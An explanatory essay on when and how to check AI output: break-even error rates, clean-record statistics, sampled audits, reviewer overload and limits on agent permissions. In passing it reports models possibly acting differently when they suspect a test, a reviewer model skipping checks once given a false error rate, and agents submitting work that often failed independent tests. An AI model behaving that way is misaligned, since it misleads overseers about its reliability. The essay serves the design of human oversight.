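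AI reviewers can switch abruptly from checking nothing to checking everything, even when a light check would be useful. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs with nine figures each. The prompt counted looking up a figure as 3 minutes and letting an error through as 10 hours, so checking all nine (27 minutes) broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything.

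But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer was good at guessing which figure was wrong. A check consisting of one lookup breaks even at an error rate of only about 1.6% (3 ÷ (0.32 × 600)). At a 5% error rate, it would have saved about four minutes more per brief than a full check. Before concluding that checking isn't worthwhile, a developer should work out the break-even rate for the quickest useful check as well as for the most thorough one.

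### When the reviewer and the employer have different stakes

The person who decides how carefully to check often bears little of the loss. In Huang and colleagues' default example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Take a worker who is poor at checking (an ability of 0.1) and for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5 points. With the AI at 65% accuracy, the results are:

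| | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand (75% accurate) | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate without checking (65% accurate) | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Delegating to the AI is the right choice for the worker, given what the worker gains and loses, but it leaves the employer worse off. This happens even though the worker isn't lazy and judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

A better AI can make this worse. Suppose a faster worker with the same checking ability can do the task for 1 point. When the AI is 65% accurate, this worker prefers to work by hand, and the employer gets 7.2 points. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts delegating without checking, and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2. At 95%, delegation is good for both of them, but no worker would check at all, while the employer would want some checking from anyone with a checking ability above 0.16.

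The numbers are illustrative, and a calibration with data from one radiologist showed how the model could be applied but did not show that it predicts behaviour. Still, the conflict is easy to recognise in code review. If a missed error costs the company $2,000 but costs the reviewer the equivalent of $500 in embarrassment and extra work, the company's break-even error rate is 4% and the reviewer's is 16%. At an error rate of 10%, the company wants a careful review, but the reviewer has good reason to skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for conscientious people, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

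The people who would bear the loss should therefore set L, and the reviewer should not be allowed to replace it with their own estimate. Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, though it may also encourage people to look busy. Making checks easier avoids that problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which people examined AI output more closely when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

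### What a clean record can justify

A developer may want to stop checking a model that has made no errors for months. The strength of that evidence depends on how many outputs were checked. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so 300 checks without an error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

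*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a developer's check catches only 80% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.25% rather than 1%. A checker that shares the model's errors could miss the same mistake every time and report no errors at all.

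In the code-review example, the developer would need just over 90 clean reviews to show that the error rate was below the 4% break-even rate. Counting false alarms, each review of a correct change costs $65 on average, so the whole record costs about $6,000, or three times the $2,000 loss. The record always costs about three times the loss, because a larger loss lowers the break-even rate and proportionally increases the number of clean checks needed.

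Reviewing outputs until the record justifies stopping can be a good investment when thousands of similar changes will follow. It is impractical when errors are rare but could cause very large losses. If one error could cost $10 million, the developer would need about 460,000 clean reviews, costing $30 million, before it could justify ending the checks. A record of 300 clean checks is consistent with an error rate of just under 1%, which would mean an expected loss of nearly $100,000 per output. The developer has to keep checking such outputs or limit what the model can do so that the loss can't happen.

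Overestimating how reliable a model is is usually worse than underestimating it. In Lijo's theoretical model, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error. If the reviewer believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who believes the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes.

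The experiment with Sonnet 5.5 supported the same conclusion. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and errors got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the reviewer had the true rate. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. A developer should therefore give an AI reviewer a measured error rate or none.

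But a record can also show that checks are unnecessary. In another part of the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs and made no errors in the 140 that were checked. This put its error rate below about 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check broke even. The developer of such a system could therefore have skipped the full review at those stakes, though it would have needed the 140 checks to know this.

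### New versions and models that recognise a test

A clean record from one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next, because the new version may fail on different tasks even if it does better on benchmarks. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) lists stable behaviour across model versions among the requirements for using AI in a regulated firm, but does not measure it. There is no standard rule for how much less an old record should count. The cautious course is to restart the count of clean checks and use the old results only to decide where to look first. The same applies after a major change to the model's instructions or tools.

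An unexpected error may also mean that something has changed. Baudin's blog gives the example of a supplier with three bad parts in a million deliveries. One bad part in today's delivery is strong evidence of a new problem, and the blog recommends inspecting everything until the supplier has recovered. For a model that normally errs 2% of the time, one error is not evidence of a change. Deming warned against both overreacting to random variation and missing a real change, and recommended control charts, which mark the range that chance alone usually produces. By the usual formula, a model with a 2% error rate should make about four errors in a sample of 200 and very rarely ten or more. Six errors would be no reason to change anything, but ten would justify an investigation.

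The problem is more serious if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, because the sample is then biased. If it works carefully on anything that looks like a test and carelessly otherwise, 300 tests without an error establish a low error rate only for tests. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong error rate. The UK AI Security Institute's replays of newer Claude models suggest this is a realistic concern.

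The best protection is to sample real work after the model has finished it. The task then can't reveal which outputs the developer will examine, because nobody has chosen them yet. This works for code and reports, which the developer can hold back until the audit is complete, but not for actions that take effect immediately.

### Auditing a sample

A random audit shows how often a developer's model errs, but it does little to stop errors from getting through. In Baudin's example, a factory that inspects none of a delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of sending only good parts to production. Inspecting 510 of them raises that only to 99.8%. An audit is useful because it helps the developer decide what to do about the outputs that nobody checked.

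A small number of audits can reveal common problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inside AI companies pick pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. Bodkin and colleagues also want the consequences set in advance, so that a failed audit pauses the work until the staff understand it. It would help if developers did the same for audits of outputs, since managers under deadline pressure will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

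Auditing can be more efficient if the model, or a separate checker, gives each output a confidence score. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that audits every output scoring below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random. Suppose the developer wants at most 10% of errors to go unaudited and spot-checks 5% of the high-confidence outputs. Each error found by a spot check then represents about 20 errors, most of them unaudited, so the method raises the threshold sharply. It lowers the threshold slightly when a compulsory audit finds an error, which gradually reduces the number of audits.

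Unlike Deming's rule, this method doesn't need a stable error rate, so it suits a model that changes over time. But its guarantee gets stronger only as errors accumulate, so it is weak when they are rare. With a 5% spot-check rate and a setting of 0.05 for how fast the threshold moves, it takes about 400 errors to guarantee that the share that escape is within 10 percentage points of the target. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, so the share in any one run may be further off. The method also assumes that the auditor is always right, and it counts every error equally, whether it costs $20 or $2 million.

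Confidence scores are often poor, too. Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork, aiming to leave no more than 1% of the results wrong. When the models stated no confidence, a person had to review every result. When they had to cite sources and state their confidence, a person had to review only 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. On summaries, however, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Ahuja also found that one of the study's answer keys was wrong, so two models had been marked down for correct answers. An auditor should therefore recheck a surprising error before counting it.

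### Choosing full, sampled or no checking

Suppose a developer's model makes 2,000 code changes a month, and a review has the same cost and accuracy as before. The developer could decide what to review as follows:

1. *Group the outputs by what an error would cost.* Here 1,500 changes affect only the wording on screens, and the other 500 affect payments.
2. *Set L for each group.* The people who would have to deal with the errors put the loss at $300 for wording and $20,000 for payments. The break-even rates are about 27% and 0.4%.
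3. *Audit a random sample of finished work from each group.* The auditors use a more thorough check than the routine review, which would miss a fifth of the errors. They find 3 errors in 150 wording changes (2%) and 3 in 50 payment changes (6%).
4. *Compare the plausible range with the break-even rate.* With samples this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6% for wording and from 1% to 17% for payments. But the first range is entirely below its break-even rate and the second entirely above, so the developer doesn't need a larger audit.
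5. *Choose the level of checking.* A programmer reviews every payment change, which prevents an average loss of $960 for about $65. Reviewing a wording change would prevent a loss of less than $5, so the developer only audits 50 of those a month. It expects to find about one error and would find about 13 if the rate reached the break-even point, so even this small sample would reveal a change that mattered.

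If the estimated range for the error rate includes the break-even rate, the developer can enlarge the audit, but small differences from break-even matter little. With a $2,000 loss and an error rate of 3%, reviewing every change wastes only about $17 per change. At 6%, skipping the review costs about $31 per change. When the evidence is balanced, continuing to review makes sense because overconfidence usually costs more than unnecessary review.

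Stopping all checks, including the audits, makes sense only when an error would cost so little that review wouldn't be worth its cost at any error rate. In this example, that means an error costing less than $75. The developer should check every output that could cause a catastrophic loss, whatever the audits find.

The developer should also decide in advance when to repeat the calculation, such as when it adopts a new model version or an audit result falls outside the usual range. The loss can change even if the model doesn't, for instance when a program written for one office goes to every customer. A cheaper or better check lowers the break-even rate, so reviews that weren't worth their cost last year may be worth it now.

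## What to do when there is more output than anyone can check

A developer may know that every payment change is worth reviewing and still not have enough people to review them all. The break-even formula considers each review separately and assumes a reviewer is available. Suppose a reviewer can examine 16 changes a day, 5% of changes are wrong, and review catches 80% of errors. If the model produces 16 changes a day, about 0.16 errors a day get through. If it produces 160 and the reviewer still examines 16, about 7.4 errors a day get through, which is 46 times as many errors for ten times as many changes.

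### How much AI now writes

The share of Google's new code generated by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google says its programmers review this code. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI writes more than 80% of the code for AI systems at Anthropic, and that programmers must check it line by line because the model too often invents something that doesn't work. The change reaches well beyond AI companies. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents opened more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes that wait for somebody to accept them) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

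The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much code there is to review. If Google's programmers still write as much by hand as they did in 2024, a rise in that share from 25% to 75% means the company produces three times as much code as before, and nine times as much AI code. If the total has stayed the same, reviewers have no more to read than in 2024.

These figures also don't show how closely anyone reads the code, since "reviewed" could mean an hour of testing or a ten-second glance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people take part in the work, not how often they check it. A programmer who types an instruction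 and accepts the result unread has steered the change, and the other 12% of changes may have passed stricter tests than any reader would apply.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much work one person may have to supervise. Some leading AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the price Sumner gave for the Bun rewrite, that would pay for translating about 75,000 lines of code, which would take nearly 21 hours to read at one line a second. Much of the money may go on experiments, but nobody spending that much can be reading everything the agents produce.

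### Why deploying unchecked work can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this imbalance will keep growing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long the world takes to reveal a mistake. The two costs divide work into four zones:

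| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Competition then pushes firms to use work from the runaway risk zone without checking it. Suppose an output earns a firm $100 and a full check costs $120. The output is wrong 5% of the time, and an error costs the firm $400 and other people $4,000. If the firm uses the output unchecked, it earns $80 on average, but other people lose an average of $200. If the firm checks the output, it loses at least $20. Society as a whole would be best off if the firm didn't produce the output, but the firm makes the most money by using it unchecked.

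Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of qualified reviewers to shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which agents are taking over, and experts help train their own replacements by writing down what they know.

The paper is theoretical, and much of its conclusion follows from the assumption that verification depends on human time. Its argument that firms have an incentive to deploy unchecked work is convincing when a firm can pass its losses on to others. The argument is weaker when a developer uses the work itself, because the developer then bears most of the losses from mistakes. Whether checking stays expensive depends on the kind of work.

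### Where checking has become cheaper

With certificates and differential testing, a laptop can already run some checks by the thousand. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats mathematics and computer science as major exceptions in research because a computer can often check the work. Even in mathematics, Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than mathematicians can review them. A proof checker can confirm the steps, but people still have to work out what the theorem means for their field.

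In most other disciplines, the gap between how fast ideas can be proposed and how fast they can be tested is widening, according to the article. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Google's research agent, Co-Scientist, took two days to suggest five explanations, and it ranked the team's unpublished answer first. But if the team hadn't already done the experiments, Penadés could not have recognised that answer as correct rather than as one of five plausible ideas.

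In another of the article's examples, expert judgement could not have replaced the experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind is describing its own product's successes, and a fair count would include the suggestions that failed. Still, an expert reviewer who preferred Peltz's list would have rejected the better candidates. Automated laboratories may reduce the labour of such tests, but researchers would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

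The argument of Catalini and colleagues therefore holds for work that needs a person's judgement, a physical experiment or a long wait, but not for work that a program can test against a precise specification. A developer has some control over this, because writing a specification or a good test suite can make a hard-to-check task easy to check.

### Checking an article can cost 169 times as much as writing it

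*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of writing false or misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. Seven language models used seven methods to write 5,880 articles on 60 topics, either inventing each article or distorting a true one. An AI agent with web search then checked the facts. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing, depending on how the article was produced. A publisher with equal budgets for writing and checking could therefore check between one article in 169 and one in three.

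The articles were meant to mislead, so they were probably harder to check than an honest model's work. But the figures cover only an AI agent's costs, and a human fact-checker would presumably cost more. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost also rises whenever writing gets cheaper, even if checking costs the same. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether a check is worthwhile, because that also depends on how much harm an error would do.

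Some of the articles cited real institutions and made claims that the agent could not settle without an expert or unpublished data. Articles that looked important could also go to the front of the queue and use up the time available for everything else. A developer can avoid some of this by sorting its own queue by what each output will be used for. How important or well sourced an output looks is a poor guide, because a model can very easily make it look that way.

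### What happens to reviewers under load

Submissions used to take effort to produce, which kept some poor work from reaching a reviewer. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that even a plausible scientific paper once took expertise and months of work, which kept out many people who weren't serious. Agents remove that barrier. In trials reported in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one model submitted work every time, but independent tests accepted only 44% of it. A programmer who was stuck would often have said so, leaving the reviewer less to read.

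Many programmers admit that they don't check everything. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on another survey, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in review being seen as a bottleneck. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they work.

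Records of actual reviews are better evidence. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 programmers in 103 projects before and after agents began contributing. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 programmers in projects with no active agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. Programmers who worked with agents even tested their code slightly more than before. This counts against the idea that agents make people careless, but developers that rely on review still have a problem, because less detailed reviews catch fewer errors whatever the cause.

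More errors seem to get past review when an agent wrote the code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 agent changes that projects had accepted with 5,044 human changes to the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed fixing, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agents may have had different kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of their code. In about 70% of cases, the agent that had made the original change also made the fix. This saves people work, but the agent may repeat its misunderstanding in the repair.

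Approval prompts raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This could mean that users approve requests without checking them, or that most of the requests are reasonable. To find out, a developer could plant a few harmless requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. If users approve nearly all of those too, the prompts provide little protection, and the developer would do better to show fewer, saving users' attention for actions that are hard to reverse.

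Reviewers can also hand the job to AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. The organisers of such a conference may believe that people are doing all the checking when AI is generating about a fifth of the reviews.

### When an independent check is impractical

Checking a model's work sometimes takes more effort than redoing it. Suppose a model summarises 40 contracts and the developer wants to be sure the summary omits no important clause. Somebody has to read all 40 contracts, and by then they could have written the summary themselves. The model saves time only if the developer can accept an occasional omission. Checking a quoted clause against its contract is still easy, so parts of the summary may be worth checking even when a full check isn't worthwhile.

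In other cases, nobody qualified is free to check the output. Only a few people may understand an unusual proof or a thirty-year-old payroll system, and they have other work. But a developer should be wary of this excuse, because developers often cause the shortage themselves. A developer that cuts its review staff and triples its output could reverse both decisions.

Delay can also make an output useless. An agent that detects an intruder may recommend disconnecting a server, and an hour's review would give the intruder another hour to copy data. The developer can let the agent disconnect machines that are easy to reconnect, and can review the decision afterwards. It can also test the agent on simulated attacks beforehand, when there is time to examine its mistakes.

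The hardest outputs to check are claims that can't be confirmed for years. No reviewer can confirm today that a treatment will slow ageing or that a ten-year market forecast is right. Reviewers can check the sources and the arithmetic, but their approval is still weak evidence that the claim is true. Recording each forecast with a date and a probability will at least let the developer measure the model's accuracy later.

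A good reason for not checking an output doesn't make the output more reliable. A developer that can't check an output has to decide whether it could tolerate the consequences if the output were wrong. If it couldn't, it should not let anything important depend on that output.

### Five ways to reduce the load

A developer with too much to check can make each check easier, reduce the harm an error does, or reduce the amount of work. The main options have different costs:

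| Response | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Require outputs in a checkable form | Extra work for whoever produces them | The form may omit something that matters |
| Limit permissions | Agents are slower and less useful | People may act on a wrong answer themselves |
| Check a sample | A steady amount of reviewers' time | Errors remain in everything outside the sample |
| Use AI checkers | Computing, and tests of the checkers | The model and its checker may share errors |
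| Produce less | Lost output | The remaining work still needs checking |

Ma proposes making papers easier to check by publishing a "blueprint" with each one. The blueprint lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and records which of them support or contradict each other. In an ordinary paper, every reader has to work out these links from the prose. If a blueprint takes the author two hours and saves each reader 30 minutes, four readers together save as much time as the author spent. Ma has built only a prototype, so nobody yet knows how much time a blueprint would save. A model could fill in a blueprint with false links as easily as it writes false prose, but a reviewer could test one link without reading the whole paper, and several reviewers could share the work.

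Developers can ask their models for something similar now. A code change could come with a list of the requirements it meets and the test for each one. A market analysis could give the source and calculation behind every figure. The model does most of the extra work, so this is one of the easiest responses for developers, but it works less well for some outputs. For example, a list of sources can support the facts in a strategy paper without showing that the strategy is wise.

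*Permissions.* An agent that can only propose changes, or edit drafts that are easy to restore, can do little damage by itself. Unlike review, such limits work equally well on ten actions and ten million. They also reduce the harm from errors, so fewer outputs need checking. However, people have to do whatever the agent is not allowed to do.

*Samples and AI checkers.* Checking a sample shows a developer which kinds of work go wrong most often, and so where its reviewers are most useful. AI checkers can examine everything, but Catalini and colleagues warn that they create false confidence when they share the model's blind spots. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate possible discoveries, check them and keep whatever passes. As such a system uses up the easy discoveries, real new ones become rare, and a checker that wrongly accepts a fixed share of bad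 candidates may then let in more false results than true ones, even if it shares none of the model's errors.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 ways to speed up a developer's software each week. At first, 200 are new and work, 500 don't work, and the rest repeat earlier ideas. A checker that accepts 90% of working ideas and 5% of bad ones lets through 180 good ideas and 25 bad ones. A year later, only 20 ideas a week are new and work, while 500 still don't work. With the same error rates, the checker now lets through 18 good ideas and 25 bad ones. It would have to accept fewer than 3.6% of the bad ideas (18 ÷ 500) to keep good ones in the majority. The developer therefore has to keep measuring what share of the *accepted* work is wrong, and should be especially careful if it trains its next model on that work.

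A developer can reduce output by capping the number of changes awaiting review and having its agents stop when the queue is full. Managers may dislike paying for idle agents, but a change that nobody can check may do more harm than good, like the $100 output that cost other people $200. Ma notes that the computer science section of a major preprint archive limited what it accepts in October 2025. It began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere first, because AI had made them so easy to write. The rule shifts the burden of review to journals and conferences and delays good surveys along with bad ones.

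The best first step is usually to limit models' permissions and require outputs that can be checked, because both make every later check easier or less urgent. AI checkers can then remove obvious faults before a person looks. If high-stakes work still piles up faster than people can handle it, the developer has to produce less of it, since faster reviews would only hide the problem.

### How organisations ration zero trust

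Security teams have faced the same shortage in adopting zero trust. Gartner, a research firm, reported in April 2024 that 63% of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. Zero trust calls for checking every request, but most of these organisations had applied it to half or less of their systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less. For 78% of the organisations implementing it, the work took less than 25% of the cybersecurity budget. These figures are more than two years old, and coverage has probably grown since.

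This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget if the right systems come first. A firm gains more by putting a gateway in front of its payroll database than in front of the canteen menu. It may leave an old machine behind the perimeter for years because the machine can't run the necessary software and would cost too much to replace. But managers may then hear that the firm "has zero trust" and wrongly assume the old machine is covered.

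Human review of outputs is harder to scale than access checks. Once an organisation has built a policy engine to check access and connected a system to it, evaluating each further request takes almost no effort, so coverage can keep growing as the organisation connects more systems. A human review takes about as much effort the thousandth time as the first, so a developer that relies on people may never get beyond partial coverage. Test suites and proof checkers are more like the policy engine, since most of the effort comes before the first use. It makes sense to build them for the kinds of work that models produce most, and to keep people's hours for outputs that need judgement.

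A developer needs a list of the kinds of output that nobody checks, with the largest loss each could cause and the name of the person who accepted that risk. A security team can usually produce a similar list of the systems it still keeps behind the old perimeter.
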